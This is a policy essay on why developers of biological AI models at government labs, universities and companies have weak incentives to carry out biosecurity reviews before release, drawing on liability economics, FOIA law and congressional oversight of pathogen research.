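# Incentives for Biosecurity Caution at Government, Academic and Commercial Developers of Biological AI

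## Developers, biosecurity review and the incentive problem

Biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biology. Researchers use them to work out the shapes of proteins, propose new drugs and predict how a virus will change. Some are dual-use, meaning they can help with beneficial work but also with causing serious harm. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, gives the example of a tool that predicts how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Those predictions would be useful both to vaccine developers and to someone trying to design a more dangerous virus.

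Developers largely decide whether anyone checks a biological AI model for biosecurity risks before release, so what they stand to gain or lose by checking matters. These developers include national laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and companies, which answer to different people.

### Biological AI models and frontier language models

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a general protein model that can also propose new proteins. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, is a similar model for DNA that can assess mutations and write new sequences.

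Frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose text models, also answer biology questions, but they learned their biology mostly from text and reply in sentences. A biological model such as AlphaFold 3 takes a sequence and returns a structure, a score or another sequence, which the user has to know how to use. Biological models are also much smaller, which puts them within reach of a university group. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, the largest training runs in biology used roughly a hundredth of the computing power of frontier language model runs, and most of the biological models in its database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters.

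Language models and biological models also need different tests. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that testers can give a language model written questions, or measure how much better people do at a task with its help, whereas a model of genomes needs a computational task. For Evo 2, the testers repurposed ProteinGym, an existing benchmark for protein design and for predicting how well a mutated protein will work. The two kinds of model are not entirely separate, though. Pannu and colleagues see early signs that language models can help people use biological models for complex tasks, which would matter a good deal if it allows people without the training to do them.

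### The kinds of developer

Epoch AI's database holds 1,196 models released since September 2024, including frontier language models. Universities produced the vast majority. Companies are far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable (for example, because of citations or publication in *Nature* or *Science*), though frontier language models raise the corporate share of that list. Epoch AI had information about organisations and countries for only about 72% of models, and it knows little about the models that drug companies build and keep in-house.

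A national laboratory is a US government research laboratory, usually run by a contractor for the Department of Energy. Staff from three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley, took part in Carter and Butchello's project. The contractor employs the scientists, and the government pays for the work with money that Congress appropriates. Universities are either public, like the University of Washington with its Institute for Protein Design, or private, like Stanford. State governments back the public ones and trustees govern the private ones, but in both, a professor with a grant often decides in practice what a research group puts online.

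Non-profit institutes such as Arc are funded by donations and grants and answer to a board. Some fund other people's models as well as building their own. Companies answer to investors and customers, and range from start-ups to Google DeepMind, which is owned by one of the world's richest companies.

Real projects mix government, academic and commercial developers. If a start-up designs a model with a university laboratory and trains it on a government supercomputer, it is not obvious who decides whether to release it. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and one national laboratory in Carter and Butchello's case studies built many of its datasets and design tools with academic and industry partners. Assessing a mixed project requires finding out who holds the trained model and can refuse to hand it over, because pressure on any other partner works only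 by influencing that holder.

### Open weights, safeguards and managed access

A model's weights are the parameter values set during training, and they hold what the model has learned. If a developer publishes them (open weights), anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Copies also spread when other people build on the model. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database (253 of them) is a finetune, an existing model trained further for a narrower job, and 58 of those started from the ESM-2 family of protein models. Publishing the code and training data without the weights leaves some protection, but only while retraining costs more than a misuser can afford.

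A safeguard is a measure that reduces misuse, such as leaving out sensitive training data, filtering outputs or restricting access. The Arc Institute left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of Evo 2's training data, and EvolutionaryScale did the same for the open version of ESM3. Few developers of biological models take such measures. Epoch AI cautions that someone who has the weights and the right data can train the missing ability back in.

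Managed access means letting only vetted users reach a model, with stricter checks for riskier models. It often works through a hosted service, where the model stays on the developer's computers and the developer can monitor requests for unusual patterns or refuse them. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 through a hosted service, but Google DeepMind lets only academic and other non-commercial users download the weights. Companies also have commercial reasons to tier access, so tiers alone are weak evidence of concern about biosecurity.

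Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels. At the lowest, a developer may release everything to everyone. At the highest, the full model goes only to identified users with a specific project that needs it. The developer verifies the project by checking grant papers or asking a colleague of the applicant. A developer who hosts the model can apply the checks for the next level down, because they keep some control over it.

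### What makes a review careful

In a biosecurity review, people who can change a model's release check beforehand whether the model could help someone cause biological harm. Five features distinguish a careful review from a token one, and an outsider could in principle verify each of them.

1. It comes before the release decision. With open weights, a review that comes afterwards can only describe what has already happened. Carter and Butchello would have developers start before training, while the training data and the plans for hosting are still open to change.

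2. Its assessors are independent, in the sense that they gain nothing from the release. They also need to know things that model builders usually don't, such as where bioweapons projects get stuck and what sort of people attempt them. Carter and Butchello found that well-resourced developers in industry, non-profits and government laboratories had assessed their own tools, each in its own ad hoc way. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, nobody had published a third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

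3. It tests what the model can do. Epoch AI draws a useful line between a risk assessment (threat modelling, a written analysis, a talk with biosecurity experts) and an evaluation, which puts a risky task to the model and looks at the result. Pannu and colleagues want evaluations to cover abilities, such as raising a pathogen's transmissibility, and not a list of named pathogens, since a list misses whatever is new. There is a hard limit here. To know that a designed protein really works, someone has to make it, and making a dangerous one is itself a hazard, so testers need harmless stand-ins.

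4. It can change the release. Pannu and colleagues ask developers to fix in advance the result that would count as too dangerous and the action that would follow, for instance removing data, restricting access or submitting the model to a government risk-benefit assessment.

5. It leaves a record. Some companies have kept the content of their biosecurity evaluations private on the ground that the details are themselves dangerous to spread. That is a fair worry, and a confidential copy with a government office or with other developers would meet it. With no record at all, an outsider cannot tell a review from its absence.

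All five concern procedure, so a review could have them all and still misjudge the model, especially since, according to Carter and Butchello, nobody has yet established best practice for assigning risk levels.

### The incentive problem

Biosecurity review takes a developer's time and money, but nearly all of the benefit goes to others. A short formula shows the size of this mismatch.

Take a developer who is about to release a model. Let C be the cost of review, including staff time, outside experts, delay, and whatever it costs to act on a bad result, such as hosting a model that the developer would otherwise have given away. Review lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp. The other quantities are:

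- H, the harm if the catastrophe happens
- a, the chance that someone traces the harm to the developer and punishes it
- W, the most that the developer can pay
- R, the developer's reputational or political loss
- S, the penalty for skipping review, which the developer suffers whether or not any harm follows

If the catastrophe happens and a court orders payment, the developer pays H or W, whichever is smaller, written min(H, W). Suppose the probability of catastrophe is p without review and p − Δp with it. Skipping review then costs the developer p × a × (min(H, W) + R) + S on average. Doing it costs C + (p − Δp) × a × (min(H, W) + R). Subtract one from the other, and review pays for the developer only if

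Δp × a × (min(H, W) + R) + S > C.

The core of this comes from the economics of accidents. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a party chooses the level of care x that minimises x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}, where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q the chance of a lawsuit, h the harm and y the party's assets. R and S are additions for this case. For society as a whole, review is worth doing if Δp × H exceeds C.

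In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, review costs $200,000 and lowers the probability of a severe pandemic costing $1 trillion by 5 in a million. There is no penalty for skipping review. If the pandemic happens, the developer has a one in ten chance of being traced and punished, in which case it would lose $400 million, made up of the $300 million it is able to pay and $100 million in reputation. Review is worth $5 million to society (5 in a million times $1 trillion), which is 25 times its cost, but it is worth $200 to the developer (5 in a million times 0.1 times $400 million).

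So the developer, if it cares only about its own losses, skips the review. It would take a model for which review cut the probability of catastrophe by a full half a percentage point, a thousand times more than in the example, before the sums came out the other way. Changing the other numbers helps less than one might expect:

| Change to the invented example | What review is worth to the developer |
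|---|---|
| No change | $200 |
| Misuse always traced and punished (a = 1) | $2,000 |
| Ten times the wealth (W = $3 billion) | $1,550 |
| Ten times the reputational loss (R = $1 billion) | $650 |
| All three of these changes together | $20,000 |
| A penalty for skipping review (S = $250,000) | $250,200 |

Only the last row covers the $200,000 cost. At a one in ten chance of being traced, the developer would need about $400 billion at stake for its own fear of harm to justify that cost. If it were certain to be traced, it would still need $40 billion. Very few companies have that much to lose, and no university laboratory does.

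### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it could cause, so lawsuits do not fully deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one because either would take all their money. Another example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may also spend too little on safety. In Shavell's model, a party with few enough assets takes no care at all when it is liable for every accident it causes.

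Being too poor to pay is different from never being caught, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize earlier writers for using the two as synonyms. In the invented example, if the developer is always caught but its wealth stays the same, review is worth $2,000 to it. If its odds of being caught stay at one in ten but it has enough money to pay the whole trillion dollars, review is worth about $500,000, which is more than review costs. Better forensic science would therefore do little by itself to make review worthwhile for a developer of ordinary size.

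Both weaknesses are likely with biological AI. An attacker may have used several models, or altered an open one on a private computer. A court may also decide that the attacker's crime, rather than the developer's carelessness, caused the harm.

Some of Shavell's remedies for judgment-proof parties suit developers of biological AI better than others. Compulsory insurance works if the insurer can see how careful the client is and set the premium to match. Otherwise, insured parties may take less care than before. An insurer also seems unlikely to write a trillion-dollar policy for a protein model. Allowing only rich parties to develop these models would shut out nearly every academic group, including those whose models are harmless. Extending liability to a richer body that controls the developer, such as a parent company, works better where such a body exists. Criminal penalties can deter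 people who have no money, but they are expensive for society to impose. The remaining option is direct regulation of safety, which requires precautions whether or not anyone is hurt.

The formula understates the private value of review under a negligence rule, where a party pays only if it took too little care. It assumes that a developer is punished equally for harm from a reviewed model and an unreviewed one. Under negligence, a developer that did a proper review would owe nothing, so review would save it all its expected damages, not only the part that review prevents. Shavell observes that this makes incentives sharper. If the probability of catastrophe without review were 10 in a million, the private value of review in the example would rise from $200 to $350.

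### Penalties tied to harm and penalties tied to review

A developer suffers a penalty tied to harm only if misuse happens and someone traces it to the developer's model. These penalties include court damages, which are min(H, W) in the formula, and public disgrace after an attack, which is R. The tiny Δp and the uncertain a shrink both. A penalty tied to review, S in the formula, applies when the developer skips review, whether or not harm follows, and only the chance that nobody checks shrinks it.

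S, the penalty for skipping review, need not be large. If a funder audits one project in four and withdraws $1 million from any group that skipped review, the expected loss from skipping is $250,000, which is enough in the invented example. A university can bear a $1 million loss, so the judgment-proof problem hardly arises. Reputational losses can count as either R or S. Scorn after a disaster is part of R, while a customer or journal that turns away an unreviewed model imposes S.

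The main reason not to tie every penalty to precautions is the cost of checking them. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates this with restaurants. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. A restaurant that could be sued for negligence will install one, because going without means an expected liability of $4,000. Verifying that a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, which a regulator who inspects every restaurant must spend on each. A court checks only after a fire, so it spends an average of $5 per restaurant. Negligence liability therefore leads restaurants to install the same sprinklers at a hundredth of the enforcement cost.

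But the restaurant can pay for its fire, and everyone knows who caused it. Shavell gives inability to pay and difficulty in proving causation as reasons why a society might prefer regulation despite its cost. In his 1983 model, it is usually best to combine regulation with liability, because liability leads riskier parties to take more care than the regulator's minimum. But if the chance of a lawsuit or the party's assets are low enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. A developer that values review at $200 surely meets that condition. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) reaches a similar view of whole classes of activity, with lawsuits suited to ordinary accidents and direct control needed for significant hazards to health or the environment.

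Penalties tied to review are also weakened by the reviewer knowing less than the developer. In Shavell's model, a regulator who cannot tell the parties apart has to set one standard for all of them, so the safest take too much care and the most dangerous take too little. Most biological AI models probably carry little risk. Reviewing all 1,196 entries in Epoch AI's database at the hypothetical price would cost about $239 million, much of it spent on models that nobody could use to hurt anyone. This supports a cheap first sorting by risk, using levels like Carter and Butchello's, with full review only for models not sorted out as low-risk.

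A checker can also punish only the failures it sees. Penalizing developers for not filing a document will get documents filed, but it will not ensure that the documents reflect tests by independent people who could have stopped the release.

The cost of review differs between developers too. In Carter and Butchello's case studies, small organisations worried about paying for hosting, lawyers and the staff time needed to check users. The national laboratories were confident they already had the necessary computers, contract lawyers and vetting procedures. A penalty large enough to make a national laboratory carry out a review might therefore still leave a small institute better off skipping it.

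### Professional norms and conscience

One objection is that many scientists would review a dangerous model even if S were zero, because they don't want to help kill people or because their colleagues expect it.

The formula can also include concern for strangers. Suppose the person deciding counts each dollar of harm to strangers as some fraction v of a dollar of their own. That adds Δp × v × H to the left-hand side. This term isn't capped at W or multiplied by a, because concern for others doesn't depend on legal liability. In the invented example it comes to v times $5 million, so a v of 0.04 is enough to justify the review. On these numbers, ordinary decency outweighs any threat of legal liability, and an account of developers that omits it may leave out the largest term.

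However, the term depends on the scientist's own estimate of Δp. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is a tenth as large needs a v of 0.4, and someone who has never thought about misuse feels no pull. According to Shavell's 1983 paper, the shortfall in care gets worse when parties underestimate a danger that the regulator understands. In biology, the people who build models are mostly not the ones who know how weapons projects succeed. Conscience can also work against caution, because many scientists regard sharing code and weights as a duty. Pannu and colleagues note that academic norms and incentives push towards open release.

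Professional norms, the expectations of colleagues, work like a penalty tied to review if colleagues notice a skipped review, and like a lower C if people come to treat review as a normal part of the job. There is some evidence that such norms exist. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, have signed a voluntary statement, Responsible AI × Biodesign, that commits them to evaluate AI systems for safety and security concerns before release. Two of Pannu's co-authors signed it. According to their paper with Pannu, the signatories did not define the dangerous capabilities and had not yet discussed standards for a rigorous evaluation. Colleagues would therefore find it hard to specify what a developer who skipped the evaluation had failed to do.

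## Congressional oversight and public records as checks on government developers

The managers of a government laboratory may have little to fear from lawsuits, partly because the United States limits when people can sue it. But Congress can embarrass them in public or cut their budget, and it doesn't have to wait until someone is hurt. If that threat is real, it works as a penalty tied to review (S in the formula), and government developers should review their biological AI models more carefully than private ones do. That conclusion needs four premises:

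1. Public developers have to answer to Congress and the public.
2. Someone notices when a developer's biosecurity review is lax or missing.
3. The penalty reaches the people who decide whether to release the model.
4. The penalty makes those people more careful, and not merely more secretive or afraid to do anything.

The law largely determines who must answer to Congress and to public records requests. The rest depends on how Congress and the agencies behave. The closest comparison is federally funded research on dangerous pathogens, which Congress has monitored for more than a decade.

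### How Congress oversees agencies

The Constitution does not mention congressional oversight. According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), it is an implied power, and the framers had in mind the British House of Commons' investigations of ministers. Committees can summon witnesses and demand documents from agencies and private companies, by subpoena if necessary.

Other tools apply mainly to the government. Appropriations committees set an agency's budget each year and can forbid it to spend money on a particular purpose. Inspectors general audit programmes and investigate misconduct within their departments, and they report to Congress as well as to the department head. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an audit agency that works for Congress, examines programmes that committees ask about and recommends changes, which agencies may decline to make.

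Congress has less direct influence over a national laboratory than over an agency. It can question Department of Energy officials, but any pressure has to pass through the department and then the contractor that runs the laboratory before it reaches the person who uploads a model.

Hearings seem to change what agencies do. After faulty Firestone tyres killed more than a hundred people, Congress told the road-safety agency to build a system for collecting defect reports by mid-2002. The agency delayed until a House subcommittee criticised its head at a hearing that year, and it finished the first phase nine months later. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2018) examined 14,431 agency failings and found that those that got a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than otherwise similar ones that did not, or about 47 fewer repeat failings a year.

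Committees choose their targets, so some unmeasured difference between the two groups may explain part of the gap. A bigger limitation for biological AI is that Feinstein drew his list from inspectors general, GAO and newspaper editorials, so it included only failings that somebody had already noticed. His result supports the premise that penalties work once a lapse is discovered, but it provides no evidence about whether lapses will be discovered.

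He also found that committees leave some failings alone because they fear that the publicity from a hearing would lead to legislation they dislike, since only the full Congress can change the law. The subcommittee that pressed the road-safety agency also oversaw the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but it held no hearing on the commission that year despite heavy criticism from consumer groups. A committee that wants American biotechnology to grow quickly could have a similar reason to avoid a hearing on an unreviewed model.

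### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways Congress can oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of the agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain, and it responds to their complaints.

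McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints from citizens and interest groups, to "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress itself examines a sample of agency conduct. Patrols spend time on conduct that bothers no voter and miss violations outside the sample. With alarms, people with a grievance search for violations at their own expense and are grateful to the legislator who helps them. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) likewise note that committee chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents.

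Researchers disagree about how much Congress still monitors agencies before problems arise. According to the summary of her study in LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*, the political scientist Elaine Kamarck believes that Congress still responds to scandals but has become less willing to monitor agencies in advance. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, concluded from an exploratory analysis that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed. Both could be right, since an active Congress might still spend most of its effort on scandals.

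Fire-alarm oversight, in which Congress responds to complaints, depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. People who live beside a leaking waste tank know that they have been harmed and whom to blame. The future victims of a pandemic don't know who they are, and nobody can see the danger added by a model that has not been reviewed. If complaints come only after an attack, this kind of oversight is no better than penalties tied to harm.

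In the invented example, suppose a scandal would cost a laboratory a $10 million programme. If the scandal can come only after a catastrophe that someone traces to the model, the threat of losing the programme makes review worth $5 more to the laboratory (5 in a million times 0.1 times $10 million). If auditors instead check one release in 50, and Congress cuts the programme whenever they find no review, the threat makes review worth $200,000 more, which is the full cost of the review.

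Public alarm can prompt oversight before anyone is hurt. In 2012, two groups of scientists published experiments in which they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. No one is known to have fallen ill, but GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) counts this work among the incidents that led people to question federal oversight. The government paused funding for similar research in 2014 and adopted a new review process in 2017. The alarm came from a frightening result that anyone could read about. A biological AI model might produce one too, but a missing review is much harder to notice. Experts can see that a laboratory has published a model's weights, but they can't tell whether it reviewed the model unless it also publishes the review.

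Routine audits don't need an alarming result to trigger them, but they are slow. GAO's 2023 audit took 16 months, and its next one, published in 2026, took two years. A laboratory could train, release and replace a model in that time. If the model's weights were open, the auditors' findings could help only with the next release.

### Freedom of information requests

Public-records laws let outsiders help scrutinize government developers. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone may ask a federal agency for records without giving a reason. The Act applies to executive agencies such as the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), but not to Congress, the courts, companies, private universities or non-profit institutes.

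The requester describes the records, and the agency has 20 working days to decide whether to release them, or longer in unusual circumstances. But many requests take months or years. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to a more senior official and then sue, and the agency must justify its refusal to the court.

In response to a public records request, an agency only has to look for existing records. It does not have to answer questions or write anything new. If nobody had reviewed a model, the agency would answer a request for the review by saying it found no records. That reply would be useful evidence of a lapse but not proof, because the reviewers might have kept no notes or the file might be somewhere the agency did not search.

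Public access to a national laboratory's records under the Freedom of Information Act depends largely on whether they count as agency records. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Court had held that the data of federally funded private researchers were not agency records because the agency had never obtained them.

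Those rulings alone might put a contractor's files out of reach. But under its own regulations, the Department of Energy will release records that a contract makes government property, even when the contractor holds them, unless an exemption applies. Its laboratory contracts usually give the contractor ownership of some records, such as personnel files, legal advice and licensing negotiations. A biosecurity review of a model, done as part of the laboratory's research, would probably belong to the government, but a lawyer's memo about licensing the same model might not.

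The Act has nine exemptions, and several of them could cover a biosecurity review:

- Exemption 1 covers classified information. An official has to have classified it properly, and the fact that it would be awkward or alarming to release is not enough.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. A 2002 bioterrorism law, for example, lets agencies withhold details of which laboratories hold certain dangerous pathogens.
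- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information, which could include a company's contribution to a joint model.
- Exemption 5 covers documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including the deliberations that precede a decision. A reviewer's draft advice against releasing a model would usually qualify. A final decision and the reasons adopted for it would not, and neither would purely factual material that the agency can separate from the advice.

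Since 2016, an agency that withholds records under a Freedom of Information Act exemption, such as the one for deliberations, has also had to foresee actual harm from disclosure.

The Freedom of Information Act has no general exemption for information that is merely dangerous. Agencies used to withhold some sensitive material under Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps and data on explosives stored at a naval base. A civilian agency would now need another ground to withhold an unclassified account of how a tester got dangerous designs out of a model. Classifying the account might work, but it would prevent most outside scientists from helping to fix the problem.

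States have their own records laws, which apply to most public universities. Someone could request a copy of a review from the University of Washington but not from Stanford. However, Pennsylvania's law exempts large universities such as Penn State from most of its requirements, and several states protect unpublished research. Requesters can also use FOIA to get data from federally funded research at private universities, but only if the findings have been published and an agency has relied on them in making a rule with the force of law. Few biological AI models are likely to meet that condition.

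### Laboratory accidents and candour

Records requests have exposed failures in biological laboratories. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University, a public institution, caught brucellosis in a laboratory, and the university failed to report the infection to the federal government as the law required. The following year the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, obtained records of the infection under a Texas law that does not cover private universities. Federal regulators then suspended the university's work on dangerous pathogens, and it paid a $1 million penalty.

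In 2015 Alison Young and Nick Penzenstadler of *USA Today* used records requests and other methods to document hundreds of accidents and safety violations at U.S. laboratories. The records requests had limits, however, because federal regulators would not name the laboratories with the worst records.

The Texas A&M case supports most of the argument for public records as a check on developers. The university had to answer records requests, an outsider noticed the problem, and the penalty stopped the work in question. But the penalty followed a breach of a reporting duty, and the infected worker had a diagnosis and medical records. A developer that skips biosecurity review breaks no similar reporting rule, and there is no patient whose records could reveal the lapse. A requester would have to suspect that a particular model had not been reviewed and then look for a document that might not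 exist.

The threat of exposure could also make reviewers less frank. If a scientist writes that a model might help someone enhance a virus, and the laboratory releases it anyway, the memo would embarrass the laboratory if it became public. Exemption 5 offers some protection from journalists, but FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress, and committees can publish what they obtain. The laboratory's managers may find it safest to discuss the danger aloud and keep the written record bland.

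Officials responsible for pathogen research make a similar case for confidentiality. NIH told GAO that it kept its reviews of individual proposals private so that reviewers could criticise the proposals candidly. Health department officials also said that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in risky research. The threats are a good reason not to publish names. It is plausible that reviewers write less frankly when they expect publicity, but GAO's evidence for this comes from the officials whose secrecy it was criticising.

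Withholding hazardous details from the public can also be justified. GAO's later audit describes a 2001 experiment in which scientists made a mousepox strain that could defeat vaccines, and the worry that terrorists might do the same to smallpox. Publishing how to unlock a biological AI model could pose a similar risk. Officials could still publish the number of reviews, their outcomes and the type of safeguard imposed.

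### The record on federally funded pathogen research

In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created a review process for proposals that would make a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The funding agency, usually NIH, identifies a proposal that is "reasonably anticipated" to involve such a pathogen and refers it to a department-level group. The group weighs risks and benefits and makes a recommendation, which the funding agency may reject. Because the review takes place before the work starts and funding is at stake, it is stronger on paper than any check applied to most biological AI models.

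In a 2023 audit, GAO assessed the process against five requirements for effective oversight: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and enforcement authority. Two of the audit's main criticisms concern whether anyone would notice a lax review.

HHS had no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". By September 2022 the department had reviewed three proposals, all from the same NIH institute. Outsiders could not tell whether three was the right number, and the department's review group could review only what the funding agency sent it.

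HHS also did not disclose the review group's members or their qualifications. This made it harder to judge whether they had the necessary expertise, even for GAO, which has access to officials and documents and is about as capable a monitor as Congress has.

The review altered what scientists did in the few cases that reached it. The group's advice is not binding, but GAO found that the two projects NIH funded after review carried conditions consistent with that advice. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH had referred four projects by July 2025. Three went ahead only after changes or with parts removed, and the fourth received no funding.

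The response to GAO's criticisms was much weaker. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations to define "reasonably anticipated" and to explain how the review group works. Three months after the 2023 report, a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether risky research was outpacing safety policy, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The biosafety of risky research* (2025). Both recommendations were still open in December 2025.

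Agencies had usually acted on GAO's recommendations about the safety and security of pathogen research, carrying out 49 of the 58 it had made in a decade. But the White House rejected a 2009 GAO proposal to put a single federal body in charge of assessing high-containment laboratories.

The 2026 audit found that HHS had not published a good deal of information about its own reviews, including the risks and safeguards it had reported to the White House for individual projects. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to. Officials at two other HHS agencies supported releasing more, including the number of projects refused because of their risks. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation, though it promised future transparency.

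Openness has increased where a rule required it. Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions that receive its funding for certain genetic research to post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings online. The policy covers private universities, which state records laws do not, and lets outsiders check the minutes without having to guess which records to request.

Political attention has also led to blanket bans. The 2014 funding pause at first affected 21 projects and lasted until a new review process took effect in 2017. One HHS agency now declines to fund any gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism a new or stronger trait) that involves manipulating pathogens. In June 2025, NIH suspended funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research on the President's orders.

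In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) announced a government-wide ban on such research, which he said fulfilled a pledge from his confirmation hearing to become NIH director. The ban may be the right decision, especially as four of the eight experts GAO interviewed doubted that the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments. But officials who fear a hearing may find a ban easier to defend than careful review of each project.

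The attention did not extend to models either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern. The day after the announcement, a Senate committee questioned the former NIH official Anthony Fauci. His testimony renewed attention to the claim that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). This focus on a disaster that has already happened is what one would expect of fire-alarm oversight.

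### Biological AI models before Congress

Congress has held several hearings on AI and biology since 2025. In June 2025, two House Science subcommittees heard from an official of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory at a hearing on national priorities in biotechnology, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Pursuing the Golden Age of Innovation* (2025).

Jassi Pannu, who led the paper on capabilities of concern, was among the witnesses when the House Energy and Commerce oversight subcommittee took up biosecurity in December 2025. In her written testimony, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), she said that developers were often releasing more capable biological models without basic safety assessments. Her warning was a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, but she named no laboratory whose managers the subcommittee could call in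 to explain themselves. In the exchanges highlighted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, members asked about helpful uses of AI, orders for synthetic DNA and early signs of misuse.

The House Science Committee took up the subject again in 2026, when two of its chairmen wrote to the heads of the Department of Energy, NIH and the National Science Foundation to ask how their agencies protect biotechnology research against security risks, according to the committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security*. Legis1, a political news service, reported that the committee's investigations subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on biotechnology and biosecurity for 16 September.

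None of these hearings is known to have examined a decision to release a particular biological AI model. The letters concern biotechnology in general, and GAO's two reports concern laboratory work on pathogens. It is harder to rule out that an inspector general's audit or a records request has covered such a decision, since requesters often don't publish the replies. A national laboratory deciding in 2026 whether to publish a model's weights would have no well-known case of Congress punishing a laboratory for skipping the review.

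Members also press agencies to share more data. *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, describes a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2026 to give American researchers easier access to high-quality biological data. Better data would help with medicine, and such a bill need not conflict with controls on the few dangerous datasets. But a laboratory manager who hears Congress ask for faster progress and wider access, and never for a particular review, can reasonably conclude that delay is the greater political risk.

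Pannu asked Congress to authorise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already tests language models with their developers, to define the small set of biological models that need oversight and to develop pre-release tests for them. GAO or an inspector general could then check a laboratory's releases against a standard. Without one, auditors would face the problem GAO had with the phrase "reasonably anticipated", and each laboratory could decide for itself whether its model needed a review.

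## Mission mandates and government sponsors at national laboratories

The agency that funds a model has much more direct influence than Congress over the person who uploads it, and can attach conditions to its funding. One argument for trusting national laboratories is that they work for agencies concerned with security, and so would be careful even without oversight from a congressional committee.

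A mission mandate is the set of purposes that a government gives an organisation through laws, contracts and orders, and funds it to pursue. Triad National Security, a contractor, runs Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons. Los Alamos explained in R&D World's *Managing Disease Spread Through Accessible Modeling* (2017) that it counts its infectious disease research as part of its national security mission because the work protects against biological threats. Other national laboratories have different mandates; Lawrence Berkeley, for instance, does unclassified science.

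A security mandate could make a laboratory more careful in three ways:

- It brings expertise and secure computing. Some of the staff understand weapons, and the laboratory can run a model on machines that outsiders cannot reach.
- It comes with a sponsor, the agency paying for the project, which can order the laboratory to restrict a model.
- It may create a culture in which people are used to withholding results and to asking who needs to see them.

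Expertise and computers mainly reduce the cost of review. Suppose that, in the invented example, they cut it from $200,000 to $20,000. Fear of punishment after a catastrophe still makes review worth only $200 to the laboratory. But a manager would now order the review if she weighed harm to strangers at least 0.4% as heavily as harm to her own laboratory, down from 4% before. Good resources make caution easier, but someone still has to want it or order it.

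### Two laboratories and their models

Two of Carter and Butchello's six case studies concern unnamed US national laboratories. One laboratory makes datasets, software and design systems for biodefence. Because it believed some of these could be misused, it consulted biosecurity experts on an ad hoc basis and then sorted the collection into tiers. It has published some datasets and tools in full, but it plans to share the design systems that include generative AI models (models that propose new designs) only with vetted collaborators, such as academic groups and biotechnology companies. Other systems feed experimental results back into the generative models, and outsiders can use these only on site, under direct supervision.

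The consultation seems to have influenced who gets access to what, which many biosecurity assessments do not do. But Carter and Butchello do not report whether the experts tested the models or only discussed them. The laboratory thought such judgements should be more systematic and transparent. Its funders generally decided which users needed vetting, and the laboratory carried out the checks.

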